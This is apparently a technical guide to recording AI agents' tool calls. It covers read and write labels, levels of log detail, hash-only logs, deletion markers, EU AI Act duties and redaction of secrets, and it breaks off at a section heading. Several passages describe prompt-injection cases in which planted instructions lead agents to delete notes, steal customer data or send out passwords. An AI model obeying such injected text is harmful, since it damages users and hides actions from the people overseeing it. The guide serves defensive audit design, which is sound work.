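CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs activity in a customer's cloud account, can include a `readOnly` field in each entry. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* gives `DescribeTrails` as an example of a read and `DeleteTrail` as an example of a write. Entries for both reads and writes include the request's parameters. Elements of the response are included only for actions that create, update or delete something, and the response field is `null` for reads.

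A `null` response doesn't prove that a call was read-only, because some writes also return nothing. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes a sample entry for a `StartLogging` call with `readOnly` set to false and a `null` response. The separate `readOnly` flag is therefore necessary to tell the two kinds of call apart.

AWS sets the read-only flag for its own operations, so customers don't have to rely on the developers of thousands of servers to set it, but mistakes still occur. On AWS re:Post, the company's question forum, a reply to a user's report promised to mark the operation `DescribePackage` as read-only, and the user then suggested another operation with the same problem. Both were reads labeled as writes, which is the safer error. If a customer uses the flag to log only writes, a mislabeled read takes up a little space in the log, whereas a mislabeled write would be left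 out.

### Recording reads more thinly

There are good reasons to omit the results of reads, as CloudTrail does. A coding agent may open hundreds of files before it changes one line, and their contents can take up most of the log. A read leaves nothing to undo, and an investigator can often repeat it. Storing the results also creates a second copy of the company's private data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes another risk, raised by the law firm Redgrave, that if a log shows an assistant opened a file, the opposing side in a lawsuit may demand that file.

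Leaving out read-only calls removes a smaller share of log entries than it used to. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Reads may still account for most of the stored text, since a file search may return thousands of lines and a refund returns only a few.

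Recording too little about a read can hide the reason for a later write. The second refund on order 4417 made sense only because the log held the 20 refunds that the model had seen. Yao and colleagues tested a more dangerous case, in which the read-only tool `list_notes` returned a list of notes followed by a planted instruction to delete another note. Four of the five inexpensive models they tested deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Without the results of reads, a log of these runs would show a deletion that the user hadn't asked for, but not what prompted it.

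Read-only calls can also leak data. The Model Context Protocol blog describes what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. At the shop, the agent could read a complaint that contains hidden instructions, then follow them by looking up a list of customers and opening a web address that includes their details. None of these three calls changes the shop's data, so a log that leaves out reads has no entry for the theft. If the log keeps the arguments but not the results, the shop may know that the agent searched for "customers in Lyon" but not which 300 people it has to warn.

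### The missing file names in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that audit log entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can open a company's documents, sometimes didn't name a file Copilot had used to answer a question. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this could happen by chance, and that organisations using Copilot before 18 August may well have incomplete logs. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the problem in a conference talk in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

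Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it in August 2025 and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix and found the file names in the new entries.

An auditor who only counted entries might have missed the gap. By design, the log records a file that Copilot opens as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user, so there was no ordinary access entry to compare against.

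Operators can often reconstruct a missing record of a write because its effect still exists. For example, a payment service can list the refunds it has issued. A read usually leaves no trace in the data, so if the only record omits the name of the file the agent read, nobody can identify it later by examining the files. Operators can store less about each read than about each write, but they need to be at least as strict about recording that it happened and which items it returned. For calls that can send data to an outside destination, operators also need to record the destination and what the agent sent.

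### A default for unclassified calls

The sensible default is to treat a call as state-changing until someone has a good reason to classify it as a read. A good reason could be that the operator has read the tool's code, that the agent's account can't write, or that a trusted server declares the tool read-only. An annotation from an unknown server isn't enough. The record should include the reason, because a tool's code can change after someone has checked it:

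```
call_31   get_order      read-only        account cannot write
call_32   fetch_page     read-only        operator read the code; can send data out
call_33   sync_catalog   state-changing   default, nobody has classified it
```

It is worse for the recorder to treat a write as a read, which may lose the old value for good, than to treat a read as a write, which only makes the shop store too much.

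Using the default to decide when to ask a person for approval would produce many unnecessary requests. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if 25 popular applications asked for approval before every call to a tool that wasn't declared read-only or non-destructive. The share of pairs in which a destructive tool could run without enforced human approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user for approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who have to approve that many harmless calls may well stop reading the requests.

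Recording a call doesn't take up anyone's attention as an approval request does, so an operator can apply the default to recording without applying it to approvals. This takes more storage, puts more private data in the log, and adds look-ups before and after each call. On servers like those in Afsar's sample, more than half of the tools would start out as state-changing. The shop can quickly reduce the extra recording by classifying the few tools its agent uses most. This doesn't help with a shell tool, whose class depends on each command, so a coding agent that works mainly through the shell will still have most of its calls treated as state-changing.

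## How much detail to keep: names, hashes or full content

How much to store about a call depends only partly on whether it reads or writes. For the refund on order 4417, the shop could keep one line with a name and a time, a full copy of everything the agent read, sent and changed, or something in between.

### Four levels of detail

| Level | What it adds for order 4417 | A rule the shop can now check |
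|---|---|---|
| Name and time | `create_refund`, 10:14:07 | The agent requests at most 50 refunds a day |
| Arguments | The payment and the amount, 12000 | It never requests more than 500 euros |
| Arguments and result | The refund's reference number, and the earlier refunds that a look-up returned | It stops if a look-up shows an earlier refund |
| Full content with state change | Complete copies of the changed items, before and after | It never reopens a closed ticket |

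Each level includes the ones above it. If the shop had only these four rules, a log of names and times would be enough to tell whether one of them was followed, and each further level would be enough for one more.

Operators of ordinary software already make this kind of choice. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can log the requests that pass through its central server. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four logging levels. "None" logs nothing. "Metadata" logs who made the request, when, on which resource and with which operation. "Request" adds the content of the request, and "RequestResponse" adds the content of the response.

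Kubernetes has no level for recording state changes. A user can change an object by sending only the edit, as in one Kubernetes example that replaces the value at `/spec/parallelism` with 0. At the Request level, the log then contains the 0 but not the number it replaced.

Kubernetes administrators set the logging level for each type of request by writing an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request decides its level. The sample policy logs changes to running programs at the highest level, but logs requests for stored passwords only as metadata. The password rule has to come before the broader rule that logs request contents, or the passwords would end up in the log. If no rule matches, the level is None, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*. That would be a poor default for an agent, because a new tool would go unrecorded until someone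 wrote a rule for it.

The lowest useful level, metadata, also reveals less about agents than about Kubernetes. A Kubernetes metadata entry names the operation and the resource, so a reader can tell that someone deleted a particular object. An agent's entry names only the tool. `create_refund` is fairly informative, but a coding agent's log may contain several hundred `bash` entries with no record of the commands that ran.

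### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues offer two measures for comparing such logs. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for the actions that do appear:

ACR = |S_cov| / |S_rel|

RF = (1 / |S_cov|) · Σ |F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)| / |F_obs(s)|

S_rel is the set of relevant actions, which the operator has to define. The sum runs over S_cov, the set of relevant actions for which the log keeps at least one field. F_obs(s) is the smallest set of fields a reader needs to reconstruct the outward effect of action s, and F̂(s) is the set of fields the log keeps about s.

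Take the fifty refunds for the faulty batch. Suppose a reader needs five fields for each: the operation, the time, the payment, the amount and the refund's reference number. Three logs of the same day could score as follows:

| Log | ACR | RF |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and time for all fifty refunds | 50/50 = 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| All five fields, but only for thirty refunds | 30/50 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
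| Everything except the amount, for all fifty | 50/50 = 1.0 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The first log has perfect coverage but low fidelity. A reader can tell from it that the agent made fifty refunds, but not who received them or how much each one was for.

The two measures belong together because fidelity doesn't account for missing actions. An operator could raise fidelity by deleting the worst entries, and only coverage would fall. Coverage can also fall by accident. When Kubernetes sends its records to another system in batches, it drops events if they arrive faster than its buffer can empty.

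Neither measure weights the fields by importance, so the third log looks best overall even though a reader can't use it to answer the most obvious question about a refund. Nian and colleagues also don't say which scores are good enough, so the numbers are more useful for finding gaps than for passing or failing a system.

### When one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The third log illustrates the same paper's proposition that a rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from every relevant entry. This follows from the definition of a decidable rule, which requires those entries together to contain every field the rule needs. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it means the designer of a log format can make a rule uncheckable for every future case by leaving out one column, because later analysis can't recover a value that left no trace anywhere.

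The proposition is stricter than ordinary reasoning in one respect. Suppose the rule requires a person to approve refunds above 100 euros, and the log shows an approval for each of the fifty refunds but no amounts. Every refund complied, whatever its amount. The result under the proposition is still "undecidable", because it requires the amount even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

The proposition is also too weak to be the only test. If one entry out of fifty contains an amount, the proposition no longer applies because the field isn't missing from every step, but the shop still can't check the other refunds against its 500-euro limit. An operator should therefore test each rule on individual actions, by picking a logged refund and trying to decide from its entries alone whether it followed the rule.

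### A draft standard that stores hashes

An operator who wants evidence of tool calls but no private data in the log may prefer to store only hashes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format that does this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

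Every record in the format has twelve mandatory fields. They include identifiers for the record, the agent and the session, the time, the type of action, its outcome, and the hash of the previous record. Another field marks whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action, which matters for intent records. There are seven types of action, two of which cover tools:

| Type | Required details | Optional details include |
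|---|---|---|
| `tool_call` | Tool name, hash of the parameters | Tool version, server address |
| `tool_response` | Tool name, hash of the response, identifier of the call's record | Size of the response |

The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in these records. An operator who needs them for debugging must keep them in a separate system with access controls, linked by the record's identifier. Raw inputs can still end up in error records, because these must contain a readable message, and error messages often quote the arguments that caused the error.

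With invented hashes, the refund on order 4417 would look roughly like this:

```
tool_call       create_refund   parameters 5c1e...   success
tool_response   create_refund   response   88ab...   success
```

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 90 studies, would not count a log of hashes as recording inputs and results, because they require the content itself. On the five fields from the faulty-batch example, such a log has a fidelity of only 0.4, the same as a log of names and times, unless a hash counts as a preserved field. Nian and colleagues don't settle whether it does. They list hashed summaries among the ways to limit cost and intrusion, but acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy-preserving methods keep enough detail for an audit.

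### Testing the case for hashes

The argument for logging only hashes rests on three claims, each true for some calls and false for others: a hash is short, it reveals nothing about the content, and it lets anyone confirm later what the content was. If all three hold, the shop could keep the log for years and show it to outsiders without exposing its customers.

Hashes save space for long results but take up more room than short arguments. For example, `{"amount":12000,"payment":"pay_4417"}` has 37 characters, while a SHA-256 hash, which Sharif specifies, has 64 in its usual written form.

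A hash can confirm the content only if someone still has the original. Suppose a customer claims that the agent promised a full refund by email. The customer has the email, so an auditor can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log. If the two match, the agent sent exactly that text. But if the dispute is about the arguments of `create_refund`, the customer has no copy, so the auditor needs the original arguments from the shop's separate data store.

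The raw data may be gone by the time someone needs to check it against the hashes. Sharif recommends keeping audit records for at least 6 months, or 12 for high-risk systems, but sets no period for the raw data. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* suggests deleting debug logs after 7 to 14 days. A team that followed both recommendations would be unable to check its hashes more than two weeks after recording them.

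The surviving copy must also match the original exactly. Writing `12000.0` instead of `12000`, or putting the payment before the amount, changes the hash completely. Sharif prescribes exactly how to write out the audit records before hashing them, but for tool parameters the draft asks only for a hash of the "serialized parameters". Two programs could therefore produce different hashes for the same refund even if neither tampered with it.

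A hash can reveal short or predictable content. It can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the two hashes match. There are 100,000 possible refund amounts up to 1,000 euros. If the shop had 500 payments that month, there are 50 million combinations of payment and amount. A former employee who knows the format and the payment numbers could try them all on a laptop in about a minute.

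A plain hash doesn't hide content that is easy to guess, as Sharif's sample records accidentally show. They describe a transfer of 500 pounds, but the hash given for the payment's parameters begins with `d4735e3a`, as does the hash of the single character "2". The hash given for the preceding sanctions check is that of an empty text. Both inputs are presumably placeholders, which a reader can identify only by guessing them. The usual remedy is a keyed hash, which the next section covers.

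Hashes also don't help someone find out what went wrong, and most people who read a log need to do that because they don't start with a suspicion to confirm. If the model requested a refund of 120 cents instead of 12000, the hash of the wrong amount looks as random as the hash of the right one. With only hashes, the shop can't search for refunds above 500 euros or for all the calls that touched a certain customer.

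*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A developer asks the agent to summarise some bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent then reads a file of cloud passwords, sends it to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The log shows only a series of tool calls that look legitimate. If it kept readable arguments, an investigator would see the password file and the outside address at once, but would have to guess both if it kept only hashes.

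Even Sharif's sample depends on readable content. A reader can tell that the payment was for 500 pounds only because another record lists that sum as the action's estimated cost, under `cost_estimate`. The recipient doesn't appear in readable form anywhere.

Hashes are still useful for detecting changes to the separate store. They also let even a reader who isn't allowed to see the arguments check whether the agent sent the same ones twice. A log can contain only hashes when the content is long and hard to guess, another party is sure to keep the original, and nobody will need to search it. An email to a customer may meet those conditions, but a refund doesn't, so the shop should store the refund's arguments in readable form, where only a few people can open them, for as long as it keeps the hash.

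### Deleting a record from a hash chain

Deleting records is a problem for any log whose entries are chained by hashes. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a customer can ask the shop to erase personal data. If the shop deletes a record, the hash in the next record no longer has anything to match.

Sharif's solution is a deletion marker, which the draft calls a tombstone. The shop destroys the content of the record and puts the marker in its place:

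1. The marker keeps the record's identifier, its time and its link to the record before it.
2. It states that someone deleted the record, when and for what reason.
3. It stores the hash of the original record, so that a program checking the chain can match it with the next record and accept the break.

The checking program can confirm the order of the records but not the reason for a deletion. The draft keeps any original signature, but that signature covers only the destroyed content, not the marker that replaces it. The draft doesn't require a new signature from whoever made the deletion. A dishonest operator with write access could therefore replace an embarrassing record with a marker that cites the GDPR. An auditor would see that a record was gone but couldn't tell whether a customer had asked for the deletion. The shop can reduce this risk by having a second person sign each marker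 and by keeping the customer's request elsewhere.

The marker may also leave personal data behind. Sharif recommends keeping a hash of the erased content as proof that it existed. If that content was short, someone could recover it by guessing. The draft describes the marker as free of personal data, but the same section tells operators to look for personal data "even in hashed form".

### What the log of one busy agent takes up

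Sharif estimates that a very active agent produces 10,000 records a day. At two records per call, that is 5,000 calls. The figures below assume that each call produces 600 bytes of names, times and identifiers, 1 kilobyte of arguments and 20 kilobytes of results. They also assume that one call in ten changes something, and that the old and new versions take 50 kilobytes each. These sizes are guesses, and a coding agent that reads large files could easily exceed them.

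| Level | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Name and time | 3 MB | 1 GB |
| Arguments | 8 MB | 3 GB |
| Hashes only, by Sharif's estimate | 10–20 MB | 4–7 GB |
| Arguments and result | 108 MB | 39 GB |
| Full content with state change | 158 MB | 58 GB |
| The same, plus the model's whole input at every step | 755 MB | 276 GB |

The hash-only log is larger than the one with readable arguments because Sharif's records contain many other fields. Before the last row, results add the most to the log's size, so an operator who needs to save space would do better to start by reducing those and keep the arguments.

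The last row uses a sample entry from Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, in which one request to a model contained 29,828 tokens. A token is about four characters of English text, so the request was roughly 120 kilobytes. Most of it is the same conversation sent again, and storing each new message once avoids keeping nearly all of these repeats.

Storing any of these amounts is inexpensive for a single agent. Even at a dollar per gigabyte per year, which is more than plain cloud storage usually costs, full content with state changes comes to 58 dollars. Sharif also expects compression to shrink archived records to between a tenth and a fifth of their size. The cost becomes noticeable for a company that has thousands of agents or pays for a product that indexes every entry.

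Recording also takes little time. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, stores the full arguments and output. Nian and colleagues, some of whom built Aegis, report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. For most operators, the strongest reason to store less will be the private data in the log.

### What products record by default

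Default settings cover almost the whole range. Kubernetes logs nothing until an administrator supplies a policy. Products that follow the OpenTelemetry convention start at roughly the first of the four levels. AWS's CloudTrail falls between the second and third, because it leaves out the results of reads.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, keeps the most detail. It automatically logs the name, input and output of every tool call, and has a separate entry type for a person's approval or rejection. Microsoft lists no field for the state before and after a call, so the agent's log corresponds to the third of the four levels.

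Official advice can call for less detail than a product records by default. AWS proposes seven standard fields for an agent's log: the time, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, the outcome and three identifiers. The list omits arguments and results. An operator who logged only these fields would store the agent's explanation for a refund but not the amount refunded, which is shorter and better evidence.

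An operator can run a small test to check what a product records. The shop could refund itself an unusual sum, such as 1.37 euros, and search the log for 137. If the search finds nothing, the log probably doesn't contain readable arguments, regardless of the product's documentation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Sharif presents the draft as a way to comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI built into certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that refunds broken goods probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would be.

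Three articles divide the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

- Article 12 concerns the system's design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 12*.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out.
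- Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months as well, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending law that postponed the part of the Act containing these articles but didn't change their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems (EU AI Act, *Article 12*). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates for providers and deployers.

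Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

Sharif's draft appeared after the amendment but doesn't reflect it, and it contains other errors that could mislead an operator:

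| Sharif's account | What actually applies |
|---|---|
| The logging duty took effect in August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| The six-month minimum is in Article 12 | It is in Articles 19 and 26 |
| Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards | It lists the purposes that logs must serve |
| All high-risk systems must log each period of use, the reference database, matching inputs and the people who verify results | Article 12(3) requires this only of remote biometric identification systems |
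| ISO/IEC 24970 is about the life cycle of AI systems | It is about logging |

The opening words of Article 12(3), reproduced in *EU AI Act*, restrict the list to biometric systems. BAUER GROUP's unfinished guide also presents the list as a minimum for every high-risk system, so the mistake seems easy to make.

The Act doesn't prescribe any of the four levels of detail. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes in Article 12(2): identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record for these purposes. A log of names or hashes alone would make it hard to identify a risky situation, so a provider would have difficulty defending it. Hashes with readable originals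 in a separate store seem much safer, though no court has ruled on this.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with full arguments and results fall short for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers and weak human oversight. For example, a list of tool calls can show that a supervisor approved a refund, but not whether the supervisor had the information to judge it.

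More specific requirements may come from ISO/IEC 24970, which Sharif's draft mislabels "AI system life cycle processes". That title belongs to ISO/IEC 5338 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, 2023). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes 24970 as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, refers to a 2026 edition of the international text and a final draft of the European one. The European version's listing in ISO/IEC (2025) links it to the AI Act and gives June 2027 as its publication date, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

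## Keeping passwords, keys and personal data out of the record

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions will also contain the passwords and keys the agent used, unless someone keeps them out. If they are left in, anyone who can read the log can use them.

A secret is a value that gives access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an API key or an access token (a string that a program sends with a request to prove which account it may use). Personal data, such as a name or a bank account number, identifies a customer. Nobody reading a log needs the value of a secret, but an investigator may well need the account number. Redaction removes or replaces either kind of value before the recorder stores a record or before someone sees it.

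### How secrets get into the record

Secrets enter the record most directly through commands. An agent that calls a web service from the shell may put `API_KEY=abc123` in front of the command, and a recorder that stores the arguments as written stores the key too. In a web request, the token is usually in a header (a line of information sent with the request) or in the address. The address is riskier because web servers commonly write addresses to their own logs.

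Some tools take a secret as an ordinary argument. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes a community-built server for the design program Figma that lets users set their access token through a tool call. When Trail of Bits tested them, the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf stored their conversation logs in files that every account on the machine could read.

Results seem to leak secrets more often than arguments do. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, packages of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent a new ability. They found 1,371 accidental problems in 437 skills. In 73.5% of these problems, the skill exposed the secret in its output, mostly because a developer left in a debugging line that printed it. Secrets passed in commands or addresses accounted for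 8%. Printing a secret does little harm on a developer's own screen, but a harness captures whatever a script prints and adds it to the conversation.

A secret can get into the log even when the agent isn't looking for one. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a key that was logged when an agent listed the programs running on the machine. One program's command contained the key, and the list showed the whole command.

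Agents also read configuration files, and many projects keep their passwords in one called `.env`. Vaughan (2026) writes in a personal blog post, *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, that Claude Code saves the contents of files it reads, including `.env`, as unencrypted text in its session files. Screenshots can also show passwords, which a text filter will miss.

### Leaks through saved commands and shared sessions

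Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a new command. If the user chooses "allow always", it saves the exact command, including any token in it, in a settings file inside the project. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* reports finding this file in 428 of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Credentials appeared in 33 of those files, including tokens for publishing on npm itself. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) covered the finding in April. Developers can prevent the leak by adding one line to npm's list of files to exclude.

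*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) examined 6,708 agent sessions that people had put online and found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens in those of real users. The secrets were in the models' reasoning, which the session files contain only in encrypted form, so a user who read a file before sharing it would not have seen them. One recurring cause was that users asked the agent to anonymise the session, and the model restated the sensitive values in its hidden reasoning while working out what to remove. An ordinary program outside the agent should therefore do the redaction, and anyone who shares a session should delete the encrypted blocks first.

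### One request under six remedies

Suppose the customer of order 4417 has closed the card they paid with, so the agent returns the 120 euros by bank transfer. With invented values, the request to the payment service looks like this:

```
POST /transfers
Authorization: Bearer tok_9fK2xQ7mVb4Z
{"amount": 12000, "to_account": "FR00 5512 8841", "order": "4417"}
```

Anyone with the token can send money from the shop's account. The table shows what the record would contain under each remedy. The amount can stay readable in every case.

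| Remedy | The token in the record | The recipient's account in the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | `tok_9fK2xQ7mVb4Z` | `FR00 5512 8841` |
| Reference | `connector: payments` | `FR00 5512 8841` |
| Allowed fields only | Nothing | `FR00 5512 8841`, if the shop allows that field |
| Blocked fields | `[removed]` | `FR00 5512 8841`, unless the shop blocks that field |
| Detection | `[secret]`, if the detector finds it | `[account number]`, if the detector looks for those |
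| Keyed hash | `hmac:41be...` | `hmac:c07d...` |
| Sealed storage | `[sealed 88]` | `[sealed 89]` |

The remedies are listed roughly from strongest to weakest. Giving the agent a reference in place of a token comes first because the token itself never reaches the agent or its log. Keyed hashing and sealed storage come last because they usually protect only the values that a list or detector has already identified, and sealed storage also keeps a full copy.

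### Giving the agent a reference

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe a system in which the agent works with connectors, which are named entries for outside services. For the transfer, it would work like this:

1. The agent's code sends the request through the connector `payments`, without a token.
2. A component outside the agent's sandbox checks that the request is going to the service for which the shop set up the connector.
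3. The component adds the token and forwards the request.
4. The agent's code receives the reply.

Kenney and colleagues tested the system with 16 probes, all of which gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded with the right account, but the probes found no credential in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the headers that the agent's code could read. Services that repeat back what they receive returned no token. The researchers work for the company that makes the system, and they present the test as a small functional check.

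One misconfigured connector put the key in a header, but the service expected it in the address, so the call failed without exposing anything. Operators who move keys into such a system should therefore test every connector.

The recorder has to be between the agent and the component that adds the token. A gateway that logs the request after the token is added will log the token too, unless the gateway removes it first. Kenney and colleagues advise operators to strip authorisation headers, cookies, secrets in addresses and signed links (addresses that grant access by themselves) from their monitoring data. They would keep the connector's name, the decision to allow the call and the identifiers that link records. The component that adds the token should also check replies for it, because a service might repeat the token in an error message.

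References don't solve the problem of personal data, since the agent needs the account number to make the transfer. They are also less effective on a developer's laptop, where an agent may be able to read saved logins from the disk. Hiding login storage locations from every tool is still an open item in Joshi's catalogue.

### Allowed and blocked fields

A recorder with a list of allowed fields copies only those fields, for example `amount`, `to_account` and `order`. If the payment service later adds a `customer_pin` field, the recorder leaves it out even if nobody notices the change. It also leaves out any new field that an investigator would want, so someone has to update the list whenever a tool changes.

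With a list of blocked fields, the recorder copies everything except names such as `authorization` and `password`, so the new `customer_pin` field is logged. The token is also logged if the service calls its token header `X-Shop-Key` and that name isn't on the list.

Neither list helps with free text. A shell command is a single field, so the recorder can only keep the whole command or drop it.

Existing standards leave much of the redaction to the operator. Under OpenTelemetry, products may let users filter or shorten recorded messages, but they don't have to. Shortening a message shouldn't count as redaction, because a key at the start of a long result stays in the record.

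### How well detectors work

For free text, the recorder needs a program that recognises secrets by their appearance. Many services give their keys a fixed beginning, such as `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud or `ghp_` for GitHub, so a detector can search for that beginning followed by the right number of characters. For keys without a known format, it can measure how random a string looks, usually by its Shannon entropy:

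H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of character i. The word "password" has an entropy of 2.75 bits per character. The example token has 16 different characters, so its entropy is 4 bits per character. SecretSifter, Gorijala's detector for web traffic, has a default threshold of 3.5.

This measure can't find short passwords. A string of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n, so no string shorter than 12 characters can exceed 3.5 bits, however random it is. The measure also flags harmless values such as script hashes, which look as random as keys. An investigator needs those hashes to tell which version of a script ran.

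A detector's recall is the share of real secrets that it flags, and its precision is the share of the values it flags that are real secrets. If a log contains 100 secrets and a detector flags 120 values, 90 of them correctly, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%.

These figures come from three 2026 studies. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) used 400 generated keys of ten types, mixed with 700 harmless lines. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) used 198 values from live web applications. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that marks secrets and personal data. The secrets test used CredData, a collection of program code with labelled credentials.

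| Detector | Study | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Mishra | 100% | 80–90% |
| TruffleHog | Mishra | 100% | 60% |
| SecretSifter | Gorijala | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | de Bourcy and colleagues | 75.0% | 96.5% |

The table doesn't rank the detectors, because the tests differ and none of them used agent logs. Mishra placed each key in its own file, which puts TruffleHog at a disadvantage because it missed every Amazon key that stood alone but found every one that came with its matching secret. Gorijala's test set of 198 values includes 37 encrypted values of a kind SecretSifter was built to find, and none of the other standard scanners recovered them. Another 40 are identifiers that aren't secret on their own.

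A detector can miss a key because of the character that follows it. In Mishra's tests, Gitleaks missed six of the nine key types it otherwise recognised when a comma, a closing bracket or an `&` came directly after the key. It would therefore miss a key of one of those six types in the middle of a web address, where `&` separates values, but could find it at the end.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter relies heavily on text that labels a secret. On short invented English texts, it found 70.8% of secrets when a phrase such as "my password is" came first, but only 36.1% when the secret stood alone. Unlabeled secrets end up in a log when an agent opens a file that contains only a key.

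*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues that recall generally matters more than precision, because one missed secret can lead to a serious breach. This makes sense for a scanner that warns developers, where a false alarm takes up a minute of someone's time. Precision matters more for a recorder that redacts automatically, because each false alarm destroys a value that should have stayed in the log.

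### Keyed hashes in Vault's audit log

Computing a keyed hash requires a secret key, so someone who has only the log can't test guesses against the hash as they could with a plain one. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores an organisation's secrets and hands them to other programs, uses keyed hashes in its audit log. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that Vault hashes most text values in requests and responses by default, so it doesn't depend on a detector to find the secrets.

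As with plain hashes, equal values give equal hashes within one log, so a reader can follow a token from entry to entry without knowing its value. HashiCorp's *How to Determine Hashed Values in Audit Logs* explains how an investigator can also check whether a suspected value appears in the log. If the shop hashed account numbers this way and suspected that money had gone to a certain account, it would submit that account's number, get back the hash and search the log for it.

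The method has gaps:

- Vault hashes only text. It would hash `"pin": "8302"` but leave `"pin": 8302` readable, because the second value is a number. HashiCorp recommends sending sensitive numbers in quotation marks.
- Administrators choose which additional request headers go into the log. Vault records those values unhashed unless they turn on hashing for each one.
- If an administrator disables the log, Vault loses the means to compute matching hashes for it, and nobody can check a suspicion against the old entries any more. Turning the log back on doesn't help.
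- Anyone who may request hashes can still guess. It takes 10,000 requests to try every four-digit PIN, so the shop should limit this right to a few people.

The hashing itself can fail. HashiCorp's *Vault Leaks Client Token and Token Accessor in Audit Devices* (2024) reports that a faulty update stopped Vault from hashing some sensitive values, so they were logged as plain text. HashiCorp's *Vault May Expose Sensitive Information When Configuring An Audit Log Device* (2024) describes another fault, in which administrators who turned off hashing for one log could expose secrets in their other logs too. The shop can catch such faults by sending a request with a fake token after every update and searching all its logs for that token.

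### Sealed storage

Some values have to stay recoverable, so the recorder can encrypt the originals with a public key and put only references to them in the log. It can't decrypt them because it doesn't have the matching private key. The shop splits control of the private key between two people, such as the head of support and the data protection officer, so that neither can decrypt anything alone. Each decryption should create its own record, with the reason and both names.

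If the shop uses a separate encryption key for each customer, it can also erase a customer's data by destroying that customer's key, which makes the copies in old backups unreadable. The main weakness is that the second person may approve every request without checking it.

Sealed storage suits the account number in the example but not the token, because no reader needs the token and a sealed copy would be one more that could be stolen.

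### Encoded, split and short values

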